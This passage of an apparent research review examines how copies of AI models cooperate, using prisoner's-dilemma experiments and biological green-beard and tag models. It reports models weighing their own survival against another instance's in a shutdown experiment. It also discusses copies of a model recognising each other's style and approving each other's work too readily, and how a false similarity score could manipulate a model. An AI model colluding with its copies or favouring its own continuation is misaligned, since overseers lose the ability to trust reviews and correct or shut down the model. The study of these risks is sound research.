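With the first wording, selfish players contributed more when they thought they were facing themselves, and public-spirited players contributed less. The selfish players' result fits superrational reasoning, since a player that expects its contribution to be matched should contribute everything. The public-spirited players' result is harder to explain, but Long and Teplica suggest that players given a collective instruction may have become wary of being exploited.

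The second wording dropped the per-round reminder of the opponent's name and the request for reasoning before each contribution. The effects shrank, and some changed sign. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally remarked on them, and in one game it complained of the "SEVENTH reminder" and an increasingly competitive framing.

Only the third study used real copies, with four copies of the same model in each game. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, the opposite of the two-player result. Qwen3 with the selfish instruction also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference.

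Repeated play makes these results harder to interpret. The players saw the total contribution after every round, which in a two-player game reveals what the other player contributed. A small difference at the start can therefore grow as each player responds to the other. Even so, with the first wording, three of the four models contributed amounts that differed by two to three points depending on the name in the opening round, before there was anything to respond to. The name alone must have had some effect, though its direction depended on the rest of the prompt.

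### How much cooperation varies by developer

Some models cooperate often in repeated games without being told whether the other player is like them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments.

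A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size or generation. Anthropic's four largest models had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%, and its two smaller ones were at about 40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Google's newer models cooperated more than its older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, the newer ones cooperated less, though the larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%.

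How often a model cooperates depends on the game. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's games but almost never in the one-shot game with no similarity score. The last round of a repeated game comes closer to a one-shot choice, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. In that round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed above 54% through round nine, dropped to zero. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore cooperate often for reasons unrelated to their similarity.

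### Inferring similarity from past play

Agents can also work out how similar they are. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that models which planned ahead settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either their past games with the partner or the games that both had played separately against the same scripted characters. The second version is more informative, because two agents that have never met can't be repaying each other for past cooperation.

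Meulemans and colleagues explain the result with a theoretical agent that is unsure of its own decision procedure. If past play suggests that the partner behaves as it does, the agent treats its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. They call the resulting stable state an embedded equilibrium. It resembles the similarity equilibrium, except that the agent infers the similarity instead of being given a similarity score. But past play also shows whether the partner is generous, and a model might cooperate with a generous partner out of fairness.

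### Which decision theory do models prefer?

If models cooperate because they treat their own choices as evidence, they should also favour evidential over causal decision theory when asked. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote questions about Newcomb-like problems to test this. Some have a right answer, while 130 ask for an opinion, such as whether an exact copy should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can classify each opinion as agreeing with the evidential theory, the causal theory, both or neither. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld's group found that more capable models were more favourable to the evidential theory, and Anthropic reported the same trend in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

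Newer models may prefer a third option, functional decision theory, which is related to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and also recommends cooperating with an exact copy. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it 100 times out of 100. Training can change these preferences. Kimi K2.6 became more favourable to causal decision theory after reinforcement learning in settings that resembled the twin prisoner's dilemma.

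A model's stated preference is weak evidence of what it will do. These theories are widely discussed online, so a model may have learned which one its likely readers favour. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in a different experiment suggests a gap between the preference it states and how it acts.

### Correlation, favour or suggestion?

Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed that experiment, reported in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, to separate cooperation that serves the model's own ends from real concern for another instance. Each model had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would be shut down if it ran out. It chose between packages that gave different amounts to itself and to another instance. The other instance had no such choice to make and wouldn't learn of the decision, so the model couldn't be generous in the hope that the other would choose the same way.

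The researchers described the other instance as a duplicate of everything in the model's context, and varied only whether they called it the model's "continuation" or a "fork". GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It was also willing to let its continuation be shut down to gain 100 credits itself. It seems to have treated itself and its continuation as sharing one account, which isn't quite the same as favouring its own kind. Since only one word differed, the result is also strong evidence that wording affects the model's choices.

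Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other instances' credits as highly as its own, even when those instances had different weights, and it usually accepted its own shutdown to keep another instance running. The main exception was an instance that spent its spare credits on video games, which Claude was more willing to see shut down. Here too, cooperation between copies would be weak evidence of any special regard for copies.

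Perrault and Wilder then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits for the model. Copies that reason alike could do well under this rule by being generous to each other. Claude began to value credits for its copies more than credits for other models. GPT-5.6 Sol became much more selfish, despite its unanimous preference for functional decision theory. It may have taken the average to mean its own credits, so the result doesn't clearly show whether it would cooperate with its copies.

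In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) compared the effects of correlation and identity on cooperation, using over 200,000 decisions from seven models. They varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. This is evidence against favouritism as the usual reason for cooperating with a copy. In most games, telling a model that the other player is the same model probably affects cooperation by implying that the two will choose alike.

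Suggestion is harder to rule out, because experimenters always have to tell the model something about the other player. Introducing a similarity score as a "twist" encourages the model to use it. The story used to present the game can also mislead the model. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a Qwen3 model cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, probably because it took "cooperate" to mean helping the interrogator in the story.

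The most likely explanation is a mixture of suggestion and reasoning about correlation. The models' thresholds moved with the payoffs and GPT 5.4 mini ignored every score, which suggestion alone can't explain. But Gemini and Claude cooperated on the basis of coin tosses, so reasoning about correlation can't be the whole explanation either. Many models can correctly work out what a given correlation would imply, but they accept the prompt's claim that it exists. Anyone who can write a false score into a model's context could therefore get it to cooperate while defecting themselves, and the model's reasoning would look sound apart from its initial acceptance of the score.

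## How can a shared marker sustain cooperation among strangers?

An agent that hasn't been told how similar another agent is may still notice a sign of similarity, such as a smell, an accent or a turn of phrase. Biologists have studied cooperation based on such signs since the 1960s, mostly in organisms that can't reason about each other. They explain this cooperation by how helping changes the number of copies of a gene.

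### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene can spread even if it makes an animal give up some of its own offspring to help another, because the recipient may carry copies of the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, such a gene will spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the probability that the recipient carries a copy of the helper's gene.

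In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) states that selection favours helping a relative when the relative gains more than 1/*r* units for each unit the helper loses, where *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a sibling must gain more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so a cousin must gain more than eight. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so a clone only has to gain more than the helper loses.

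Family ties matter in this calculation only because they make it more likely that the recipient carries the gene for helping. Hamilton considered the nestlings in a single nest. They are all equally related, but only some carry any particular gene for helping, and he noted that a bird able to recognize the carriers could gain a great deal. Suppose that a bird that helps has one fewer offspring and the recipient has 1.5 more. If the bird helps its siblings indiscriminately, the gene gains an average of 0.75 copies for each one it loses, so the gene dies out. The gene spreads if the bird helps only siblings that carry it, because the gain is then 1.5 copies for each one lost.

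The same arithmetic applies to strangers, as long as they carry the gene. (Strictly, *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry it than a random member of the population.) But a stranger probably doesn't share the helper's other genes. With the same numbers, those genes lose one copy each time the helper helps and gain nothing, so selection would favour a mutation elsewhere in the genome that prevented the helping. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, describe this conflict and note that biologists disagree about whether such a gene is selfish, meaning that it spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome.

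### Green beards

Hamilton admitted that it might sound improbable for a gene to cause its carriers to recognise the same gene in others. He thought it would take something like a "supergene", a group of genes so close together that offspring nearly always inherit them as a unit. The supergene would have to produce a feature that others can perceive, the ability to perceive it, and a social response to it. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gave people a green beard and made them kind to anyone else who had one, and biologists have called such genes green beards ever since.

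For years, most biologists considered green beards a curiosity. One gene seemed unlikely to produce three such different effects, and a mimic that had the beard but didn't help others could still receive their help. Researchers have since found several candidates.

One of the first examples was found in the red fire ant. In *Selfish genes*, Keller and Ross (1998) studied colonies with several queens, where every egg-laying queen has one B and one b version of a gene called Gp-9. They removed young queens, kept them apart for three days and put them back. Among queens aged 7 to 10 days, workers attacked 55 of the 90 that had two copies of B and none of the 280 that had at least one b. In a separate test where the researchers didn't intervene, such attacks always killed the queen within 15 minutes.

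Most of the attackers seem to have carried b. Of the workers surrounding attacked queens, 79% had it, compared with 66% of those near queens that were left alone. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers couldn't separate attackers from bystanders. Carriers were no more likely than other workers to attack ants of another species, so they weren't simply more aggressive.

The marker appears to be a smell. When Keller and Ross rubbed workers against queens with two copies of B, nestmates killed four workers out of ten, but they killed none of the ten workers rubbed against queens with one copy of each version.

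The fire ant's green beard works by harming non-carriers instead of helping carriers. Killing queens without b leaves more workers to raise the offspring of queens that have it. The b version doesn't take over completely, mainly because females with two copies die young. Keller and Ross couldn't tell whether Gp-9 itself or a nearby gene caused the behaviour. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* (2018) attributes it to a supergene in which the usual reshuffling of genes between generations is suppressed, much as Hamilton had supposed.

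Researchers have altered the parts of a green beard separately in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When its amoebae run out of food, they gather into a stalk topped with spores. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the other 20% die forming the stalk. The gene tgrC1 produces the marker, a protein on the cell surface, and the neighbouring gene tgrB1 produces the receptor that detects it. Both genes vary widely between strains, and a receptor responds only to a matching marker.

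Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, altered the receptor so that it was active even without a marker. They mixed these cells with an equal number of normal ones. The altered cells gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells produced 24% more spores than they did on their own. With a second mutation that had the same effect on the receptor, the figure was 33%. However, the altered cells' spore count didn't fall significantly, so the experiment is better evidence that the recipients benefited than that the helpers were harmed.

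The researchers then deleted the receptor gene. Cells without it mostly stayed out of the stalk, and their normal partners produced 24% fewer spores. The cells without the receptor produced more than seven times as many spores in the mixture as alone. They could exploit only partners whose marker matched their own, which is good evidence that the marker determines which cells receive help.

In fission yeast, a single gene may have all three effects. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, found that acid makes the cells switch on the gene gsf2, whose protein sits on the cell surface and sticks cells together in clumps. Cells in clumps survive acid, hydrogen peroxide and alcohol better, but cells that produce the protein grow more slowly in ordinary conditions.

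To test for recognition, Wu and Han mixed equal numbers of cells with and without the gene. The two strains were otherwise almost identical, so relatedness elsewhere in the genome couldn't explain any preference. After 36 hours, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in clumps and less than 20% of those floating free.

Some cells without the gene still ended up inside clumps, and carriers grew less well in mixed cultures than their starting share would predict. But non-carriers didn't take over. When they started at about 1% of the population, they stayed near that level in ordinary conditions and became rarer in acid.

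### A simulation with arbitrary tags

In these organisms, a single gene or neighbouring genes link the marker to the behaviour. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, used a computer simulation to see whether cooperation could arise around an initially arbitrary marker. Each of their 100 agents had a tag and a tolerance, both of which started as random numbers between 0 and 1. Each generation had five steps.

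1. Every agent met three others, picked at random, and had one chance to donate to each.
2. It donated if the difference between their tags was no greater than its own tolerance. In symbols, A donated to B if |*t*ᴬ − *t*ᴮ| ≤ *T*ᴬ.
3. A donation cost the donor 0.1 points and gave the recipient 1 point.
4. The program compared each agent's score with that of another agent picked at random. The higher scorer left one offspring, which inherited its tag and tolerance.
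5. Each offspring had a 10% chance of getting a new random tag. It also had a 10% chance of a small random change in tolerance, which could not fall below zero.

In the simulation, an agent donates to another if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 will therefore donate to one with a tag of 0.51 and a tolerance of 0.005, but not the other way round. Agents donated at 73.6% of opportunities, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each. Neither repayment nor reputation could explain this cooperation, because the agents had no memory, knew nothing about each other's past behaviour and rarely met the same partner twice.

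The donation rate moved in a cycle, which the average does not show. At first, tolerances were high and agents donated about 67% of the time. Less tolerant agents then did better, because they received help from the tolerant ones and gave little in return. In one typical run, the donation rate fell to 43% by generation 70. But by chance, a few agents with low tolerance had very similar tags. They helped each other, scored well and multiplied until 75–80% of the population belonged to a single group.

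The group's success didn't last. There was little pressure to keep tolerance low while no agents with nearby tags were exploiting the group, so random mutation raised the average from 0.010 when a group became dominant to 0.027 by its end. Eventually a mutant appeared whose tag was close enough to attract donations but whose tolerance was too low for it to return them. Its offspring inherited its tag, so they helped each other but not the old group, which died out. The donation rate dropped sharply during the takeover and then recovered. In the typical run, this happened at generations 226 and 356.

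Cooperation also depended on how often agents met. The cooperation rate was 4.3% when agents had two chances to donate per generation, 73.6% when they had three, and 79.2% when they had ten. Agents who meet more often are more likely to find someone with a similar tag, which gives a small group a better chance of growing.

Cooperation changed little as the cost of donating rose to 0.3 points, but declined quickly above that. At a cost of 0.6 points, agents donated only 2.2% of the time, although each donation still gave the recipient more than it cost the donor.

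### Were the agents forced to cooperate?

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that the rules forced agents with identical tags to always donate to each other, because the difference between their tags is zero and tolerance can't be less than zero. This affected most of the population. Ten generations after a group became dominant, 97% of its members had exactly the same tag.

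Roberts and Sherratt therefore allowed tolerance to fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone. The donation rate fell from 73.6% to 1.48%. In their version, agents with the same tag face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and those that take donations without giving any come to dominate.

Riolo and colleagues reproduced this result in their published reply but argued that the new version created refusers too often. I think this objection is reasonable. An agent's tolerance has a 10% chance of mutating, and if it starts at 0.01, about 16% of mutations would take it below zero. A hundred such agents would therefore produce one or two refusers every generation. Riolo and colleagues reported that cooperation could still emerge if mutation was less biased towards refusal, or if a separate trait controlled whether an agent ever donated. The amount of cooperation depended on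 several conditions, and the reply gives no donation rates for these versions.

Riolo and colleagues also distinguished the stability of one group from the level of cooperation in the whole population. Both sides agreed that selfish mutants can invade any cooperative group. Cooperation can still be common if new groups form quickly enough to replace those that collapse. Riolo and colleagues denied that they had built cooperation into the model, because donations were rare when agents seldom met or when donors had to give up a lot.

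A replication soon supported the critics on the main point. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model from its published description. Their results matched the original in most settings, but with two meetings per generation they got a donation rate of 42.6% instead of 4.3%. They traced the difference to how the model treated two agents with equal scores. Their version chose between the two at random, but the published figures closely matched a version in which the current agent kept its place.

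The table shows how the donation rate changed with the amount a donor gave up per donation, when each agent had three chances to donate per generation. The last column shows the results when offspring inherited their parent's tag with a very small random error.

| Cost of donating | Riolo and colleagues | Edmonds and Hales, ties broken at random | Same, with inexact copying of tags |
|---|---|---|---|
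| 0.1 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 24.7% | 45.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

Edmonds and Hales then changed one symbol in the donation rule, from ≤ to <, so that an agent donated only if the difference between tags was strictly less than its tolerance. An agent with zero tolerance could therefore refuse even an identical partner. Donations fell to 0.0% at every cost and every number of meetings they tried.

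They also fixed every agent's tolerance at zero, so that agents could donate only to exact matches. With ties broken at random, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than before. Even in the ordinary version, almost no donations went to agents with different tags. Tolerance of similar but different tags therefore contributed very little to the cooperation.

Tolerance could still matter for getting cooperation started. When Edmonds and Hales fixed tolerance at zero but used the tie-breaking rule that matched the published figures, no agent donated with three meetings, presumably because all the tags differ at the start, so every agent scores zero and none replaces another.

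The results for inexact copying are hard to reconcile with the original claim that similar tags are enough. Cooperation nearly disappeared when offspring inherited tags with tiny errors, even though their tags were still very similar to their parents'. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model supports a narrower claim, that agents can sustain cooperation if they must donate to partners with identical tags and groups can copy their tags exactly. Copies of an AI model easily meet the second condition, because copying a file of weights normally introduces no errors, but nothing obliges one copy to help another, as the first condition requires.

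### The same three parts in a language model

A single set of weights could give a language model all three parts of a green beard. The marker might be a characteristic phrase or a way of laying out computer code. A copy would recognise the marker if it responded differently to text containing it, whether or not it could explain why. It might then help the text's author by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma or by approving the author's work too readily. Current models may not have all three parts, and a model could favour its own style because it reads well, without recognising the author as a copy.

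A model's weights would link the marker and the tendency to help more tightly than a supergene does. Hamilton noted that, among relatives, only clones are certain to share a gene, barring mutation. Further training could act like a mutation in copies of a model, removing the tendency to help but leaving the marker. A prompt could do the same to a single copy, for example by telling it to write in its usual style but never do favours.

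The other agent also has to see the marker, so a green beard can't explain cooperation between copies that do not communicate at all. Green beards are more relevant when one copy reads something another has written, such as a draft, a review or a web page.

The analogy with genes is weakest in how selection works. A green-beard gene spreads because its carriers help each other reproduce, but a company can start a thousand copies of a model whether or not they cooperate. The copies have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's sense, but his rule doesn't predict that they will help each other unless helping affects which weights survive.

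Training could act somewhat like selection. A developer might train copies in teams, reward their joint success and keep the version of the model that did best. Riolo and colleagues noted that their own simulation could represent learning instead of reproduction, with agents imitating more successful ones. But this kind of training selects between versions of the weights. It can't favour one copy of a version over another, because all copies of a version have the same weights.

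### Why reasoning about similarity is different

A superrational agent cooperates because it expects an identical reasoner to make the same choice. In an appendix to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues argue that cooperation based on similar policies differs from cooperation based on tags or green beards, though a superrational agent may seem to be following a green-beard rule.

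Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a tag from 1 to 100 and a policy that can see the other player's tag. Both players defect in every Nash equilibrium of this game, because a player can keep a tag that attracts cooperation while switching to a policy that defects, and the other player's policy still receives the same tag. If the policies instead respond to a measure of how different they are from each other, switching policies can change that measure.

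Cooperation in a tag simulation continues because new cooperative groups keep replacing those that selfish mutants have invaded, not because it is an equilibrium between two players. This turnover doesn't occur when two copies play a game once.

The green-beard case differs because gains are counted for the gene rather than for each organism. Suppose two organisms carry the same green-beard gene, and each can either take one unit of food or give the other three. The organisms face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by taking the food whatever the other does. But if both can use the food equally well, giving is always better for the spread of the gene, because three units reach a carrier instead of one. The gene can therefore spread without either organism predicting the other's choice.

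The two mechanisms also make different predictions when only one side has a choice. Suppose the first organism can take one unit of food or give the second three, and the second has no decision to make. A green-beard gene would still favour giving. Under the similarity-based mechanism, the first organism keeps the food, because the second can't do anything in return. A selfish copy that reasons about correlated choices should also keep the food if it knows that it alone can give, because the other copy makes no choice that its own decision could be evidence about.

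Perrault and Wilder's experiment with credits had this one-sided form, so reasoning about correlated choices doesn't explain Claude Fable 5.1's generosity there. A green-beard effect doesn't explain it either, because Claude was just as generous to instances with different weights.

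## How do mimics and drifting markers undo that cooperation?

Cooperation based on a marker is vulnerable to mimics, or falsebeards, which show the marker and accept help without giving any. In the simulation by Riolo and colleagues, the mutants that brought down one group after another were only partial mimics, because they still helped their own offspring.

### How a mimic invades

Suppose every agent in a population has a red marker and helps the other red agents it meets. An agent loses 0.5 points when it gives help and gains 1 point when it receives help. Each agent has one chance to give and one to receive, so everyone ends up with 0.5 points. Then a mutation produces a red agent that never helps. It gets 1 point and leaves more offspring than the others.

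As mimics spread, there is less help for everyone, but mimics stay half a point ahead of helpers.

| Share of red agents that help | Helper's payoff | Mimic's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Once fewer than half of the red agents help, a helper would be better off with no marker, neither giving nor receiving help. Eventually the only red agents left are mimics, so the marker no longer predicts help.

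Traulsen and Nowak (2007) simulated this process in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, with 50 agents and the same payoffs. At each step, one agent compared itself with another and usually copied the other's marker and behaviour if the other had done better. Red mimics took over after about 1,200 steps, or 24 comparisons per agent. Cooperation returned at around step 4,500, when helpers with a blue marker spread. Blue mimics invaded at around step 6,000.

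Blue helpers can spread among red mimics. A single blue helper finds nobody to help and receives no help, so it does exactly as well as the mimics around it. If chance produces a second one, the two help each other and do better than the mimics. The amount of cooperation over time depends on whether helpers acquire new markers faster than mimics take over the old ones.

### What keeps marker and behaviour together

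Mimics can arise through mutation or through recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations. If separate genes produce the marker and the helping, an offspring can inherit one without the other, though this is rarer when the genes are close together (tightly linked), as in Hamilton's supergene. Without selection, the association between two genes weakens each generation by a fraction equal to the probability that recombination separates them. For genes on different chromosomes, that probability is one half, so the association halves each generation. If the probability is 1%, the association takes about 69 generations to halve.

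Even when the marker and the helping gene are tightly linked, a mutation can disable the helping gene and leave the marker intact. Mimics are less likely to arise if the marker and the behaviour have the same cause. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) develops this idea from the economist Robert Frank's work on emotions. If sympathy causes both a facial expression and a generous act, a person can't lose the generosity and keep the expression. But this protection depends on how hard the expression is to fake.

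Mimicry can also be a disadvantage in slime moulds. The cells that exploited their partners lacked a receptor gene, and such cells form few spores on their own, so selection probably removes these mutants when they have no partners to exploit. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues note that no natural strain sequenced so far has these mutations. They also found that cells lacking both the marker gene and the receptor gene did not exploit their partners.

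Helping can evolve even if it is imperfectly associated with the marker. In *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, Trubenová and Hager (2019) calculated the minimum correlation needed for unrelated individuals in random groups. If the two traits have equal genetic variance, the correlation must exceed *c*/((*N* − 1)*b*ψ), where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* is the benefit to each group member, *N* is group size and ψ is how strongly other members' markers increase helping. With 15 members and equal costs and benefits, the minimum is 0.07 when ψ is 1 and 0.71 when ψ is 0.1. When ψ is 0.01, helping can't evolve because the correlation would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

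Helping in this model is less selective than with a strict green beard, because each individual gives the same help to everyone in its group. Trubenová and Hager also let populations evolve for 500 generations and then added a single mimic. The mimic took over less often when there were more groups, but the initial correlation between marker and helping made no visible difference to how often it did. So a correlation can help cooperation start without protecting it from mimics later.

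### Escaping to another colour

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, found that a tight link between the marker and helping can even harm cooperation. In their model, if offspring always inherited the two together, cooperation was highly unstable and eventually disappeared. When separate, loosely linked genes controlled the two traits, many beard colours coexisted and helping persisted, even if the population had only a weak spatial structure.

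Tight linkage preserves whatever combination of marker and behaviour already exists, so although it is usually recommended for keeping out mimics, it also helps preserve them once they appear. A red mimic's offspring inherit both its colour and its selfishness, as reliably as a helper's offspring inherit the helper's traits. Tight linkage also prevents the offspring of red helpers from acquiring another colour. With looser linkage, some of them get a colour that few mimics have yet.

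A new colour is useful only if its carriers meet each other. When offspring live near their parents, neighbours with the same rare colour are likely to be relatives and therefore to share the gene for helping. By the time mimics become common in one colour, helpers may already be doing well in others.

Slime moulds have a green beard of this many-coloured kind. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, found that natural variation in the marker and receptor genes predicted which strains cooperated with which. The variation affected how strongly different strains' proteins stuck to each other.

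More colours also helped cooperation in a simulation with 40,000 agents on a grid. In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) gave each agent a rule for every colour it might meet, and agents did not compare those colours with their own. When the cost of helping was below a quarter of the benefit, about 90% of choices were cooperative, even with one colour. Between a quarter and a half, cooperation declined, but less so with more colours. Above a half, it disappeared with one, two or four colours, but with eight it was high on average and varied greatly between runs.

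### How many markers are enough?

Traulsen and Nowak worked out when helpers can prevail over mimics without spatial structure. Let *u* be the rate of mutations that change only an agent's behaviour, and *v* the rate of mutations that change both its behaviour and its marker. Averaged over time, helpers are more common than non-helpers if *b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/*v*.

The simplest case has *K* markers and equal mutation rates between all combinations of marker and behaviour. For any given helper, one type of non-helper has the same marker and *K* − 1 types have a different one. Comparing a helper with a non-helper means adding up what each gets from meeting one of its own type and one of the other. If they share a marker, the helper gets *b* − *c* from its own type and −*c* from the mimic, while the mimic gets *b* from the helper and nothing from its own type, so the mimic is ahead by 2*c*. If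 their markers differ, the helper gets *b* − *c* from its own type and all other payoffs are zero, so the helper is ahead by *b* − *c*. Helpers do better overall if (*K* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > 2*c*, which is the same as *b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

| Number of markers (*K*) | Calculation | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/1 | 3 |
| 5 | 6/4 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 12/10 | 1.2 |

With a very large number of markers, help only has to benefit the recipient more than it harms the helper. This result applies to large populations with weak selection and rare mutations, and the required ratio of benefit to harm is higher if mutations are more frequent. The result also describes an average over many takeovers, so mimics will still replace the helpers who carry any particular marker.

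Cooperation requires a much higher ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss when agents inherit marker and behaviour separately. A red helper can become a red mimic through one mutation, but a red mimic needs two at once to become a blue helper. Traulsen and Nowak represent each agent as a string of zeros and ones, in which one bit sets the behaviour and *L* others set the marker. If each bit mutates with probability μ, the ratio must exceed 1 + 2(1 − μ)/(μ*L*). With ten marker bits, which allow 1,024 markers, and a mutation probability of 0.001, the recipient would have to gain about 201 times what the helper loses.

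A gene that affects both traits lowers the requirement again. If half of the bits that determine behaviour also affect the marker, the required ratio returns to 3. Jansen and van Baalen found cooperation with separate genes, but Traulsen and Nowak attribute this to the spatial structure in that model.

### When the marker or the behaviour drifts

Tag drift occurs when the marker or the behaviour changes without the other. If only the behaviour changes, helpers become mimics, as copies of a language model might after further training. If only the marker changes, a helper loses the partners that recognised it but also escapes the mimics that exploited it.

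*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) compares the effects of mutations in agents' markers and in their behaviour. Each marker has one or more dimensions, such as colour and size, and a marker mutation moves it one step along one of them. A behaviour mutation gives the agent a random behaviour. The thresholds below come from Kroumi's formula for agents that help only exact matches and markers with very many dimensions. The mutation figures are averages per generation for the whole population.

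| Marker mutations | Behaviour mutations | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.6 |

When markers rarely change, helpers and mimics stay in the same few groups for a long time, so helpers have little protection from mimics. When behaviour changes often, new mimics keep appearing in groups of helpers. Less precise recognition also raises the threshold. If agents have a 37% chance of helping someone whose marker is one step away from their own, the threshold in the second row rises from 1.55 to 1.89.

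Frequent marker changes look better for cooperation in this table than in Edmonds and Hales's replication, where tiny errors in inheriting tags nearly ended it, but the two results measure different things. Kroumi's threshold is the point at which selection makes helpers more than half of the population, whether or not they find anyone to help. If markers change very often, few agents match, so even a population of helpers will give little help.

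In the extreme case, markers are assigned at random in every generation, so they carry no information about behaviour. Flaig and Houy (2021), in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*, simulated this with 2,500 agents on a grid and two markers. When the recipient of help gained 4.2 times what the helper lost, about half of the agents helped nobody by the end, and nearly 40% helped only neighbours with the other marker. When offspring inherited their markers, only about 10% of agents helped only neighbours with the other marker.

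Helping one's own colour and helping the other colour should be equally good if colour is random. Agents of the two types started with the same average payoff, but in a version with only these two types, those who helped the other colour left 1.12 offspring on average, while those who helped their own left 0.88. Flaig and Houy explain this by competition between neighbours. Whether a good payoff leads to more offspring depends on how well the neighbours did at the same time, and that relationship differed between the types. The effect appeared only in a narrow range of conditions, so it is mainly a warning that a marker without information can be harmful, not just useless.

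### Crozier's paradox

A marker can also fail by becoming too common. Animals that use inherited markers to recognise relatives need different families to have different markers. But individuals with a common marker meet more animals that share it and get more help, so the marker spreads until everyone has it. Biologists call this Crozier's paradox, after Ross Crozier.

Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, use a simple model to show how much more often individuals with a common marker find a match. Suppose a quarter of encounters are with clones and the rest are with strangers, and that 80% of the population is blue and 20% orange. A blue individual matches all the clones and 80% of the strangers it meets, which is 85% of its encounters. An orange individual matches in only 40%.

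However, the rare marker is a better guide to family. About 63% of an orange individual's matches are clones (0.25/0.40), compared with 29% of a blue one's (0.25/0.85). If help benefits the recipient three times as much as it harms the helper, and helpers are equally common in both colours, helping is favoured only when more than a third of matches are clones. It is therefore favoured among orange individuals but not among blue ones, where mimics can spread. Alan Grafen suggested that this advantage could keep rare markers in the population, but in later mathematical models it was usually too weak to make up for the missed matches.

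Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, removed most of that disadvantage by letting individuals leave a partner with a different marker and try again. In the example above, if individuals try again after 99% of mismatches, the chance of eventually matching rises to 98.5% for orange and 99.8% for blue. The better protection against mimics can then outweigh the remaining difference.

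When individuals could search without penalty or limit, a variety of markers survived wherever selection favoured helping relatives over helping everyone or no one. Recognition remained stable in more than half of those conditions even when, for individuals with the rarest markers and few relatives nearby, the total penalty from searching would be nine times the penalty from helping.

The ability to keep searching matters more than the burden of searching. In the 2023 model, a marker with no other function kept its variety when searching was unlimited, but not when the chance of trying again was 99%. The 2022 result also assumes large groups, where a match is likely to exist, but simulations of smaller groups mostly agreed with it.

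Biologists had usually solved this problem by pointing to parasites, which adapt to common genes and so give rare ones an advantage. Scott and colleagues found that this explanation works on its own only if parasites adapt quickly and do enough harm. Using the same genes for recognition and resistance can also make the population more prone to infection, because helping favours common genes. In house mice, researchers found that recognition depends on a protein in urine rather than the immune genes they had suspected.

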